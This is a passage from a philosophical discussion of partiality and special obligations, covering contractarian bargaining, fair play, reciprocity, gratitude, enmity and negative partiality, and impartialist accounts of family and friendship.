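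Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical, and its terms depend on what each person could gain. Suppose Ada could gain at most 30 from cooperating with Ben, Ben could gain at most 10, and only three agreements are possible.

| Agreement | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Smaller of the two proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 (80% of her maximum) | 2 (20% of his maximum) | 20% |
| B | 15 (50%) | 6 (60%) | 50% |
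| C | 9 (30%) | 8 (80%) | 30% |

Gauthier's principle selects B, because the person who does worse in proportion to their maximum still gets half of it. In 1986 he described this as keeping the largest concession as small as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that he later stopped treating the problem as a bargain between people who each maximise their own gain, and asked which outcome gives everyone the largest minimum proportion of their possible gain. Both versions select B here. If the figures measured Ada's and Ben's welfare on the same scale, someone who added up benefits would prefer A, which totals 26 units against B's 21.

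In Rawls's contract, by contrast, the parties choose from behind a veil that hides who they are. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, rejected this and insisted that people cooperate with full knowledge of their own circumstances, abilities and concerns. He did not let anyone start the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off, but someone with rare skills can still get better terms than someone with few skills.

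Gauthier assumed that the bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare, and his theory gives you no reason to love the people you cooperate with. It doesn't favour existing partners over possible ones. A stranger you could profitably trade with has the same sort of claim on you as your sister. The distinction that matters is between people whose cooperation could benefit you and people whose cooperation couldn't.

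Leaving affection out has one advantage, which is that it makes exploitation easier to spot. Gauthier warned that fellow feeling can lead people to put up with arrangements that would otherwise be a bad deal for them. A wife who does all the housework because she loves her family may be an example. Susan Dimock makes a related point about women, whom most cultures bring up to put other people's welfare before their own. Asking whether the wife would accept the arrangement if she felt no affection is a good test for exploitation, even for someone who rejects the rest of Gauthier's theory.

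### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart in 1955 and John Rawls in 1964 derived duties from cooperation in another way. According to their *principle of fair play*, when people restrict their freedom to keep a joint scheme going, those who benefit from it owe them the same restraint. Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. Someone who eats the dinners his housemates cook therefore owes them a turn at cooking. He owes this even if he could skip his turn unnoticed, so the duty does not depend on whether complying benefits him. The duty is a special obligation because he owes it to his housemates and not to everyone.

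Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with an example. Some of your neighbours find a public-address system and decide to use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign each of the 365 adults, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought it obvious that you need not give up your day, even though you have benefited from others giving up theirs. Otherwise anyone could place you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for.

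A. John Simmons replied that you received the broadcasts without accepting them. To accept a benefit that you can't easily avoid, you have to take it willingly and know that it depends on other people's efforts and sacrifices. The housemate who sits down to dinner every night accepts it in this sense, unlike a neighbour who occasionally overhears a good joke. This answers Nozick, but it also means the principle applies to fewer people. Most citizens have never accepted national defence in this sense, because they get it whatever they do.

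George Klosko tried to cover such cases by arguing that people can owe their share towards goods that almost everyone needs, such as defence and public health, without having accepted them. Records and funny stories are not goods of this kind. But the obligation may then come entirely from the importance of the good. If clean water is so vital that everyone must help to provide it, perhaps we should help people who lack it whether or not they belong to our scheme.

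Even if the principle of fair play holds, it creates only a limited obligation. A housemate who has cooked on all his evenings has done everything it requires. If he then has a single dose of medicine that would help a stranger more than it would help one of his housemates, the principle gives him no reason to favour the housemate.

### People with little to offer

If moral claims depend on mutual advantage, those who cannot offer any advantage seem to have no claims. Infants, people with very severe disabilities, animals and people not yet born all have little or nothing to offer in a bargain. Cohen (2016) notes in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that Gauthier sometimes suggested his theory excludes such beings. Rawls also left people with severe disabilities out of his contract, and Beaudry takes this exclusion as a starting point in *The Disabled Contract*. But Gauthier's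 difficulty is worse because his bargainers start only from their own interests.

One reply is that the agreement is only hypothetical. Eggers argues in *Applied ethics* that it is a mistake to exclude small children or comatose patients merely because they cannot actually consent, since nobody has signed the contract. Eggers is right about consent, but the objection also concerns what people can contribute, and imagining that a severely disabled man can speak for himself does not give him anything to trade.

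Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that contractarians can include nearly everyone with a disability. Many disabled people already contribute, and many more could with suitable equipment or rehabilitation, so society often gains by paying for these. For those who cannot contribute, Becker proposed an insurance scheme that guarantees a decent standard of care to anyone who needs it. The first part of the argument is convincing, but the insurance is harder to justify to people who know they are healthy, because they have less reason to pay the same premiums as people at greater risk. It would make sense if nobody knew their own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers do know theirs. Self-interest also cannot lead a healthy adult to insure against having been born with a disability.

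Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that disabled people contribute trust. Cooperation works better and needs less enforcement when people trust one another, and someone who relies on carers can help create that trust by not being suspicious of them. No doubt some people do contribute in this way, but this argument makes a vulnerable person's protection depend on a kind of emotional work, which someone with too little awareness to trust or distrust anybody cannot do.

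Infants are easier to include because most of them will grow up to contribute. However, this gives society a reason to look after a healthy baby but not one who will die at the age of two. Parents will want both babies protected, and a contractarian can say that other people must agree to this if they want the parents' cooperation.

Andrew Cohen used a similar argument for animals. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she agrees to treat his dog Rosko as having moral standing of his own. If she agrees and later hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. In his 2016 article, Cohen argued that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals, though some beings may have more standing than others. Julia Tanner objected that this protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about. If Bob and Jane love dogs but eat bacon, they may agree to protect Rosko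 but not pigs.

To account for people not yet born, a contractarian can point out that generations overlap. We cooperate with people younger than ourselves, who will cooperate with people younger still, so each generation has some reason to leave resources for the next. This argument does little to rule out harms that skip generations. If a buried container of waste will leak in three hundred years, the leak won't affect anyone who could bargain about it now.

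These answers protect most disabled people and most children, which is more than critics sometimes allow, but they don't protect everyone who ought to be protected. A dying infant, a pig or a person born three centuries from now is protected only if someone in the bargain already cares what happens to them. Shared interests cannot explain why anyone should care, so the answers work best where they rely on a kind of concern that the theory was supposed to do without.

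### Whether it is concern for the other person

A farmer who cheats his neighbour at harvest time would normally feel guilty towards her. Nicholas Southwood objects that Gauthier's theory gives the farmer no reason to. The theory implies that he has acted irrationally by his own standards, so at most he should be angry with himself, as he might be after a foolish investment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that the bargain already takes other people's concerns into account. That helps to explain why the rules protect the neighbour, but not why the farmer should feel sorry for what he did to her.

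Gauthier's better answer is that people who live by fair agreements come to value one another. Something like this happens among Martu women in Australia's Western Desert. Barclay and colleagues report that these women hunt small animals and share the meat so widely that the best hunters often take little of their own catch home. The women say the reward is friendship and *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of living in a close group. In Barclay and colleagues' account, giving away so much meat shows the others how much the hunter values them, so that they will trust her to look after a child or fetch firewood. Barclay also suggests that friends who begin by trading favours can come to care so deeply about each other that they stop keeping track.

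Concern that grows out of shared interests can be real concern for another person, because what causes a feeling need not be what the feeling is about. A man who met his wife because their firms did business together doesn't necessarily love her for the sake of the business. But if he does love her, their shared interests are no longer a good guide to what he should do for her. Suppose she develops dementia and can do nothing for him, while caring for her takes all his time and money. On the interdependence rule, he now has almost no stake in her. Yet most people would admire him for looking after her, and would think that a husband who left then had never cared much about her.

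A defender of shared interests could reply that a marriage is also a shared project, which can give people reasons that outlast its benefits. That may be true, but it abandons the claim that present advantage is the ground for special concern. Soldiers, whom Aktipis and colleagues cite as a clear case of interdependence, raise the same problem. A veteran who visits a dying comrade forty years after the war gains nothing from keeping him company. If asked why he goes, he would probably describe what the other man once did for him under fire.

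## Good and ill will toward oneself as a ground for special concern

The veteran visits his comrade because of the good will the man once showed him. Many ancient Greeks thought that ill will should be returned as well. In Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus says that justice is doing good to friends and evil to enemies. He starts from the poet Simonides's saying that it is just to repay what one owes, and he thinks we owe our enemies harm. In his commentary on LibreTexts, Sean McAleer describes this view as common sense among Athenians of the time. Xenophon, like Plato a follower of Socrates, also approved of it, according to a note in the Perseids edition of the dialogue.

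Socrates replies that people often misjudge one another. Polemarchus has said that we love those we think good, so a bad judge of character would be right to help scoundrels and injure honest people. Polemarchus therefore adds that a friend must really be good as well as seem good. This meets the objection but changes what makes someone a friend. A man now counts as a friend because he is good, whoever he has been good to, so a scoundrel who once saved Polemarchus's life is no longer his friend. Strangers also have as much reason to reward goodness as Polemarchus does.

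Socrates then argues that a just person harms nobody. Injuring a horse makes it a worse horse, and he infers that injuring a man makes him a worse man, which means a less just one. Justice, he says, can't make people unjust any more than heat can make things cold. But "harm" has two senses here. Someone who loses a flat to another applicant is worse off, but he need not be any less just. Even if we should never corrupt an enemy, we might still be entitled to help a stranger instead of him. Polemarchus's definition does not cover strangers, as McAleer's commentary points out, although most of the people we meet are neither friends nor enemies.

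### Reciprocity and tit-for-tat

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour helping a non-relative who is likely to return the help. Suppose a drowning man has a 1 in 2 chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a rescuer has a 1 in 20 chance of drowning with him. If they never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from the risk he took. But if each man rescues the other once, each has exchanged a 1 in 2 chance of dying for two risks of 1 in 20, or about 1 in 10 in total.

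A cheat could accept the rescue and later refuse to rescue the other person. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, who formulated Hamilton's rule, worked out when such cheating brings no advantage. They used a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma that the two farmers faced. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who uses *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round.

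Let w be the chance, after each round, that the two players will meet again. Against a tit-for-tat partner:

- another tit-for-tat player gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w)
- someone who always cheats gets 5 once and 1 from then on, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w)
- someone who cheats in every other round gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²)

| Chance of meeting again | Tit-for-tat | Always cheating | Cheating every other round |
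|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

*Expected total payoff against a tit-for-tat partner.*

Tit-for-tat is stable if nobody gains by doing something different when everyone else plays it. Axelrod and Hamilton proved that it is stable if neither constant cheating nor cheating every other round does better. With these payoffs, constant cheating stops doing better than tit-for-tat once w, the chance of meeting again, reaches 1/2, and cheating every other round stops doing better once w reaches 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore stable when w is at least 2/3, which means that pairs play three rounds or more on average.

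Tit-for-tat responds only to conduct. If a farmer doesn't help with his neighbour's harvest because he has broken his leg, a neighbour who plays tit-for-tat will refuse to help him next time, just as she would if he had been lazy. If he plays tit-for-tat too, they will go on punishing each other in turn for an accident. When mistakes are common, players who overlook some of them do better. A farmer who helps only because he fears losing his neighbour's help gets the same treatment as one who cares about her, and someone too ill to return any help soon gets none.

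Tit-for-tat also depends on future dealings. If you will never again deal with the former neighbour who once took a risk for you, it gives you no reason to let him have the medicine. This sort of reciprocity is a case of shared interests, because each player cooperates for what he can still gain from the other.

### Gratitude, resentment and intention

Gratitude is a response to what someone meant to do. The Roman philosopher Seneca argued in *On Benefits*, in the first century AD, that a benefit consists in the giver's good will and not in the thing given. In one of his examples, an assassin's sword happened to cut open a tyrant's tumour and cured him, but the tyrant did not thank the assassin. Seneca also borrows an example from the Stoic Cleanthes, in which a master sends two slaves to find Plato. One searches everywhere and fails. The other sits down to watch a street entertainer and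 happens to see Plato walk past. Seneca would praise the slave who searched, even though the idle one found Plato.

P. F. Strawson made a similar point about resentment in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that gratitude and resentment respond to the quality of other people's will toward us. An excuse such as "He didn't see you" therefore works by showing that the injury, though no less serious, did not express ill will. He distinguished resentment from the indignation we feel when somebody wrongs a third person. Anyone can be indignant about an assault, but only the victim, or someone who identifies closely with him, can resent it.

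Trivers had an evolutionary explanation for this interest in motives. Someone who helps you without feeling any generosity may well stop when it no longer suits him, so it is useful to be suspicious of him. That may be how people came to care about intentions, but a grateful person isn't necessarily predicting future help, since people also feel grateful to benefactors who have died.

Good will toward you in particular seems to matter. Godwin would say that a benefactor's virtue gives everyone the same reason to help him, but this seems wrong about thanks, at least. If a neighbour runs into the road to pull you out of the way of a lorry, other people can admire her, but it would be odd for them to thank her as if she had done it for them. Seneca thought that if an emperor gave citizenship to all the Gauls, each Gaul would owe him something for his share in a public benefit, but not as he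 would for a personal one.

It is less clear what gratitude permits when other people lose out. If you thank your former neighbour by spending a weekend repairing his roof, you give up your own time. If you give him the medicine, most of the loss falls on the stranger, who misses out on 6 units of benefit. You own the dose, which is some justification for giving it to him, and a weight of slightly more than 1.5 is not excessive for a man who risked his safety for you. But the argument from gratitude is stronger when the grateful person makes the sacrifice.

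### The welfare tradeoff ratio

Psychologists measure something close to Strawson's quality of will. Someone's *welfare tradeoff ratio* toward you is how much she values your welfare compared with her own. If her ratio is 0.5, she will give up $4 so that you can have $10, but she won't give up $6. Researchers can estimate the ratio by offering people a series of choices like this. A weight, by contrast, is how much she values your welfare compared with a stranger's. If her ratio is 0.6 toward you and 0.2 toward strangers, the weight she gives you is 3.

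What people do to us shows the most they could value our welfare relative to their own. If a colleague knowingly takes 2 units for herself when this makes you lose 10, she must value your welfare at less than 0.2 of her own. If she takes 9 units and you lose the same 10, you can infer only that she values your welfare at less than 0.9 of her own. Your loss is the same in both cases, but she shows much more disregard for you when she takes 2.

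Aaron Sell and colleagues (2017) tested whether anger follows this logic, in twenty-three experiments across six cultures, including a community in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Participants judged how angry people would be in various situations. They thought a victim would be angrier when the harm to him was greater, when the offender had gained little by it, and when the offender had known whom he was harming. Offenders would typically argue that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known who would suffer. These arguments also fitted the theory, since each is a way of denying a low ratio.

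If people cared only about their losses, the offender's gain would make no difference, so the results support Strawson's description of resentment. However, they come from judgements about anger rather than decisions about whom to help. Sell and colleagues think anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. Whether a victim is entitled to treat the offender worse than a stranger is a moral question, and philosophers have only recently given it much attention.

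### Discounting an adversary's interests

Brandt (2020), in *Negative Partiality*, complained that philosophers had neglected the ethics of enmity since Polemarchus gave up his definition of justice. Brandt argued that at least some negative partiality is justified and that friendship and enmity both get their moral significance from a history of encounters, though of different kinds.

The best-known case comes from Lange's *Other-Sacrificing Options* (2020). Ann can help one of two colleagues prepare a document. Beth would benefit more, but she has been mean to Ann for no good reason and has ignored Ann's attempts to make peace. Chloe is new and has been just as mean to almost everyone else, but she has never met Ann. Lange thinks that Ann may help Chloe, although she doesn't have to. The relevant difference is that Beth was mean to Ann, not that Beth deserves less, since she and Chloe have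 behaved equally badly.

Lange also argues by symmetry that if a history of help and trust permits us to favour a friend, a history of hindrance and distrust should permit us to discount an adversary's interests. But Lange suspects that the permission to discount is weaker. Perhaps you may give a friend 1 unit of benefit instead of giving a stranger 5, but may give a stranger 1 unit instead of an adversary only if the adversary would gain no more than 4. If a stranger's interests have a weight of 1, the friend's then have a weight of 5 and the adversary's 0.25, rather than the 0.2 that perfect symmetry would give. In Lange's example, you may relieve a new friend's mild headache instead of curing a new neighbour's severe cold, but you may not relieve the neighbour's headache instead of curing the severe cold of someone who was nasty to you at a dinner party.

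Eskens (2022) rejects both arguments in *Other-Sacrificing Options*, a reply to Lange's paper of the same title. Eskens argues that Ann's help is only a favour, and that we may distribute favours as we like. You do nothing wrong if you bake a cake for your brother when an equally close friend would have enjoyed it more, even though neither of them is your adversary. Ann could therefore have helped Chloe even if Beth had always been nice to her.

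Eskens then changes the case so that more is at stake. Without Ann's help, Beth and Chloe will each make a small mistake for which their boss will unfairly demote them, but he or she will tell Chloe in private and humiliate Beth in front of her colleagues. Here Eskens thinks Ann ought to help Beth. If Beth had bullied and abused Ann for weeks, Eskens is less sure, but suggests other explanations for this doubt. Ann might only have an excuse for choosing Chloe, or working with Beth might damage Ann's self-respect too much.

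Eskens argues that the symmetry argument fails because closeness and wrongdoing are different kinds of ground. Parents may favour a baby who has never done anything for them, but nobody may discount the interests of a rival who beat them fairly to a job. If we may ever discount someone's interests, it must be because he wronged us. The proper counterpart of an adversary is therefore a benefactor, not a friend. Perhaps we may favour benefactors to express gratitude and discount wrongdoers to express resentment.

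This is a better foundation for negative partiality than Lange's, since it identifies what Beth did that matters. But Ann can express resentment without making Beth materially worse off, for instance by refusing to have lunch with her. Showing that Ann may also let Beth lose something important would take a further argument.

### How enmity differs from friendship

Lange and Brandt, in *Partiality, Asymmetries, and Morality's Harmonious Propensity* (2023), accept that negative partiality does not mirror positive partiality and describe four differences. They exclude small goods that we may hand out arbitrarily, which partly answers Eskens, although some of their examples are fairly small favours. The table shows the weights that some of their cases imply.

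| Relationship | Choice that may be permissible | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who have helped each other | 1 unit to the friend instead of 5 to a stranger | 5 or more |
| Someone you have helped without return | 1 unit to that person instead of 4 to a stranger | 4 or more |
| Adversary who wronged you without provocation | 1 unit to a stranger instead of 5 to the adversary | 0.2 or less |
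| Adversaries who have wronged each other | 1 unit to a stranger instead of 4 to the adversary | 0.25 or less |
| Arch-enemy | a burden of 5 units on the arch-enemy instead of 1 unit to a stranger | −0.2 or less |

The negative number in the last row illustrates what Lange and Brandt call the *normative asymmetry*. Friendship adds to our ordinary reason to benefit someone, but extreme enmity may reverse that reason, so that a burden on the enemy counts as a gain. They suggest that a blogger whose spouse has been publicly insulted by a rival may give space to the rival's critics instead of promoting an unknown scholar. In 2020 Lange had called the idea of burdening an arch-enemy in this way repugnant and looked for ways to avoid it. Lange's earlier reaction seems more reliable, because criticism on a blog is a mild and legitimate burden, and the example does little to support imposing worse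 ones.

Lange and Brandt also consider Valerie, whose bullying neighbour has flu and wants advice about medicine. They find it plausible that she may recommend a less cost-effective medicine than she could. Discounting the neighbour's interests doesn't explain this. Nobody else gains from the worse advice, so the better advice is the better choice if the neighbour's interests have any weight above zero. Lange and Brandt say that Valerie is showing reduced benevolence, not spite, but she would lose nothing by giving the better advice, so the distinction is hard to see.

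The *directional asymmetry* concerns whether people's treatment of each other is one-way or mutual. Two band-mates who have relied on each other for ten years owe each other more than a volunteer drum teacher owes a pupil of ten years. Between adversaries, mutuality has the opposite effect. A student whom a classmate ridicules on the first day may discount the classmate's interests more than two colleagues who have been rude to each other may discount one another's. This fits the idea that ill will is the ground for discounting someone's interests, since a person who has answered in kind has less to complain of. The drum teacher's case fits the parallel idea about good will less well, because her reason to favour her pupil comes from the years of help she has given and not from any good will the pupil has shown her.

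According to the *additivity asymmetry*, one bad encounter can justify lasting negative partiality, but one good encounter cannot justify lasting positive partiality. Mara tells Nora at a party that people in advertising are parasites, then insists on it even more when she learns that Nora works in marketing. Nora may keep her distance from then on. But if Karen helps Leyla find her glasses outside a station, Leyla owes Karen only gratitude. She may have to put Karen's interests before a stranger's for a while, but she can discharge that duty completely, unlike the duties of friendship. Lange and Brandt think that even a heroic rescue does not usually create a duty of friendship.

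On this account, whether you may favour your former neighbour depends on whether you have already returned his help. If you haven't, giving him the medicine might be a fitting way to do so, but otherwise his claim may now be no stronger than the stranger's. This makes gratitude sound too much like a loan. Someone who spent a weekend repairing his rescuer's roof would probably still feel, twenty years later, that the man mattered to him more than a stranger would.

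Repeated encounters also affect friends and enemies differently. Friends have more reason to favour each other after a lifetime than after ten years. Lange and Brandt doubt that enemies likewise gain more reason to discount each other's interests over a lifetime, since each comes to owe the other more reparation. Their numerical example, as printed, does not test this, because the choice is between giving 7 units to a stranger and 1 to the adversary, and an impartial person would help the stranger anyway.

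The last difference is the *scope asymmetry*. Most people think you may save a drowning friend instead of a drowning stranger. It is much less plausible that you may save the stranger because the other swimmer is an office rival who has stolen credit for your work for a decade. Only a far worse wrong could justify that. A single weight can't represent this view, because an adversary's weight must rise toward 1 as the stakes increase. Lange and Brandt suggest that deciding to avoid saving someone needs more justification than deciding to save someone. For example, a rescuer who picks a person for her striking hair seems less bad than one who passes over a person for his odd eyebrows.

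They explain all four differences by a "harmonious propensity" in morality, a tendency to preserve good relationships and dissolve bad ones. People can end a quarrel by apology, reparation and forgiveness, but they have no comparable procedure for ending a friendship. This proposal fits the limits on enmity well but fits the other findings badly. If morality favours harmony, it is odd that one rude conversation can create an adversary, or that an enemy's suffering can count as a gain.

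### Self-defence, punishment and forgiveness

Much of what people do to those who wrong them involves no negative partiality. If a man attacks you, you may fight him off, but so may a passer-by. Lange and Brandt, in *The Enmity Relationship as Justified Negative Partiality* (2025), add that self-defence answers a particular threat, whereas enmity is a continuing disposition. Once the attacker is in handcuffs, self-defence gives you no reason to care less about his interests. Punishment is impartial as well. A court should not give a burglar a longer sentence because he robbed the judge's friend. If a man has cheated you once, you may refuse out of caution to lend him money, because he will probably cheat again, and anyone who knew his record could refuse for the same reason.

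Brandt (2024), in *Forgiveness and Negative Partiality*, offers a way to test whether a wrong done to oneself matters apart from desert. Molly once plagiarised Wally's term paper. Wally can now transfer his rent-controlled lease to someone else, and Brandt thinks he may choose a stranger even though Molly would benefit more. Now suppose that the other applicant has also plagiarised, and that this was an equally bad wrong to someone else. If only desert mattered, Wally would have no reason to prefer either applicant. Brandt thinks he may still prefer the one who didn't wrong him. Many people will agree, but some because they think Wally may give his lease to whomever he likes, which is Eskens's point about favours.

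Brandt uses this permission to explain forgiveness, which he thinks is more like making a promise than overcoming a feeling. Suppose Wally forgave Molly years ago and now resents her again. On the usual view, that forgiving means overcoming resentment, it would seem that he had taken his forgiveness back or had never really forgiven her. On Brandt's view, Wally gave up his right to discount Molly's interests, so she can fairly complain if he starts doing so again. Only the victim has this right to give up, which explains why a stranger cannot forgive Molly on Wally's behalf.

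Because the right concerns only the victim's own treatment of the wrongdoer, a victim can forgive someone and still testify against him or ask for compensation. Brandt cites Martin Luther King, who called for forgiveness while pressing the claims that arose from slavery and segregation. If forgiving cancelled everything the wrongdoer owes, these demands would be inconsistent. Brandt's account is attractive here, but it depends on there being a right to discount. Someone who doubts that could say instead that the forgiver gives up a right to reproach the wrongdoer or keep her distance.

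In their paper on enmity, Lange and Brandt discuss people who have wronged each other. Most enmities begin with one person at fault and become mutual because the victim overreacts or the two disagree about what they owe each other. For example, a man whose wife has been unfaithful sleeps with her best friend and thinks this only fair. He sees the retaliation as proportionate, but she sees it as a new injury, so the quarrel continues, much as it does between two tit-for-tat players after one defects by mistake.

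Lange and Brandt argue that neither wanting an enemy nor having a bad relationship is enough to justify discounting someone's interests. Suppose Sam repeatedly betrays Celeste's confidence. If she makes his ruin her goal in life, she gains no greater right to discount his interests than if she had kept away from him. And if one of two enemies has behaved much worse than the other, he has more reason to regret the relationship but less right to discount the other's interests. The right depends on the wrong one has suffered, so people who merely dislike each other do not have it. This supports Eskens's view that the ground is ill treatment.

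### Loving one's enemies

In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus rejects the idea of showing enemies less concern. He tells his followers to love their enemies and pray for those who persecute them, because God makes the sun rise on the evil and the good alike. He adds that even tax collectors love the people who love them. McAleer comments that few people in classical Athens would have accepted the idea of loving one's enemies. Jesus's command goes well beyond Socrates, who told Polemarchus only that a just person does not harm anyone.

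How much the command requires depends on what "love" means. King stressed that it doesn't mean liking. Nobody could be expected to like people who bomb his home, but he can still want what is good for them and refuse to humiliate them when he has the chance. On a modest reading, an enemy's weight should never fall below 1, so an enemy who would gain 5 units from our help should get it ahead of a stranger who would gain 1. On a more demanding reading, enemies get as much weight as friends. The remark about tax collectors does not settle this, because it implies that returning love is not admirable, and it may still be permissible.

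One argument for the command is that an enemy's pain hurts as much as anyone else's and is no less bad because he wronged you. A more practical argument is that people are poor judges in their own quarrels, and a permission to discount an enemy's pain will mostly benefit those who exaggerate what others have done to them. King also argued that returning hatred only multiplies it, whereas love can turn an enemy into a friend. That is sometimes true, but it can't be the whole case, since the command is supposed to cover enemies who will never change.

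The most serious objection is that loving an enemy may be incompatible with self-respect. Brandt imagines a woman whose unrepentant former partner faces charges for running an online romance scam. Many people would say that she should not contribute to his legal defence, even though everyone should have access to a competent lawyer. A defender of the command can agree that she need not pay, and can add that love never required her to go back to him or keep quiet about what he did. But this reply only limits what she must give up for him. It does not show that his interests matter less. If she had to decide which of two injured men to treat first, and his injury was worse, it would be hard to defend treating the other man first.

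Confucius took a position between Polemarchus and the Gospel. According to the *Analects*, when someone asked him about repaying injury with kindness, he asked how one would then repay kindness, and recommended repaying injury with uprightness and kindness with kindness. On a natural reading, we may give a benefactor a weight above 1, but an enemy is entitled to the same fair treatment as anyone else. Someone who followed this advice could give the medicine to his former neighbour, who would gain 4 units, instead of a stranger who would gain 6. But he would give it to a man who had once cheated him if that man would gain 6 and the stranger would gain 4.

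## How impartial theories make room for family and friends

Confucius did not explain why giving a benefactor 4 units of benefit should come before giving a stranger 6. An impartialist who agrees with him has to explain this priority from equal concern for everyone. Philosophers have looked for such explanations since Godwin's time, though more often to justify favouring parents, spouses and friends than benefactors.

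### Equal concern in every choice

Sidgwick's first principle is that no one's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Nothing follows about how anyone should act until he adds his second principle, that a rational being is bound to aim at the good generally. Jollimore notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this second principle could apply to everything we have reason to do or only to what we are morally required to do. If it applies only to moral requirements, a father might have a good reason to spend money on his son even if doing so is wrong.

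Singer assumed less than this in his 1972 argument. Writing during the refugee crisis in East Bengal, he imagined a child drowning in a shallow pond. You ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes, because the child's life matters so much more. Singer concluded that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is and however many other people could help. On this principle, we should keep giving to famine relief until giving more would cause as much suffering to ourselves or our dependants as it would relieve. Singer also offered a weaker version, which lets us stop when giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought that even this version would change how people in rich countries live.

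Little of ordinary family life would survive if we counted everyone's good equally in every choice. Suppose one family lives on £40,000 a year and another on £800, and that the good an extra pound does is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume. The pound then does 50 times as much good for the poorer family. A mother in the richer family could justify buying her son a £30 birthday present only by counting his good at least 50 times as much as a stranger's, or at least 25 times as much if half the money would be lost on its way to the poorer family. Counting everyone's good equally would also require her to give up a small pleasure whenever an enemy could have a slightly larger one instead.

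Sidgwick did not want people to be impartial in everything they do. In *The Methods of Ethics* he argued that most of us can do much good only to a few people, and he feared that weakening family affection would leave only mild kindness in its place. In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, Smith describes a similar worry that if enough people tried to maximise the good impartially, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would probably end up worse off. An impartial person who believes this has a reason not to make every choice impartially.

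### The value of affection

Godwin came to think something similar. He married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft in 1797, and she died that year. In the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799), he described private affections as inseparable from human nature. In his 1801 reply to the clergyman Samuel Parr and other critics, he still judged actions by the good they do, but he accepted that affection is often the motive that does the most good. Someone who lives in a family has many chances to give small pleasures that add up, and affection at home can make him more willing to help strangers. Even so, if affection is valuable because of the good it usually does, a son who rescues his mother from the fire instead of Fénelon has a good disposition but still does the wrong thing.

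Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) worked out this kind of view in detail. It begins with John, who is devoted to his wife Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Anne might well find this hurtful, because John seems to view her, and even his own affection for her, from a distance.

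Juan is just as devoted to his wife, Linda, but he says he does things for her because he loves her. When his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who needed help most. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

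Juan is what Railton calls a *sophisticated consequentialist*. He wants to lead the life that does the most good, but he does not try to calculate the best action for every choice. He helps Linda for her own sake, and he would change his life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who plays better once he stops obsessing over winning and learns to love tennis for itself. The player would have given up the experiment if he had started to lose.

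Railton then gives Juan a harder choice. He and Linda work in different places and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her. If he had stayed at home and sent the fare to Oxfam, it would have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village and done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Juan knows this and goes anyway. Railton concludes that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the character he ought to have. A devoted Juan might do 1,000 units of good in his lifetime, while a more detached Juan would send the money every time but become cynical and do only 800. In that case the devoted character is better, although it sometimes leads him to do less good than he could.

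So Railton does not really permit the trip. Lange suggests that views like Railton's justify partiality indirectly, by showing that impartial morality requires the partial act. It often requires Juan's kindness to Linda, but not this visit. Railton does permit Juan's devotion, but only as long as no other character he could develop would do more good.

How much room an impartial theory leaves for family and friends depends a great deal on the state of the world. Railton thinks that if there is no organised disaster relief, people all over the country may have to interrupt their lives to help. With a good public system, they would probably only get in the way. Juan would have less to feel guilty about if the government had already paid for the well.

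Because Railton's argument is about the value of attachments, it supports favouring some of the people who might get your medicine more strongly than others. Loving your wife may make you a better person, but being related to a half-brother you have never met has no such effect. A disposition to remember people who took risks for you probably does some good, so the former neighbour has an indirect claim of this kind. The business partner has one only if working together has made you friends.

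### Looking after a few people

We also know some people much better than others, and this gives an impartial person a reason to concentrate on them. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, judges decisions by the good we can expect them to do, given what we believe at the time. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, illustrates this with Jill, who has to choose between two drugs and takes the one she knows is more likely to work, without stopping to think about it. She made the right decision even if the other drug turns out to have been better.

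Jackson's main example is a police squad controlling the crowd at a football match. The officers could roam through the whole crowd, helping wherever they saw a need, or each could look after one section. The second plan may well work better, even though everyone in the crowd matters equally, because the officers don't duplicate each other's work and each gets to know one group well enough to notice when something is wrong. Jackson thought that families and friends are like sections of the crowd. But an officer should leave his section if he could make a real difference to serious trouble elsewhere.

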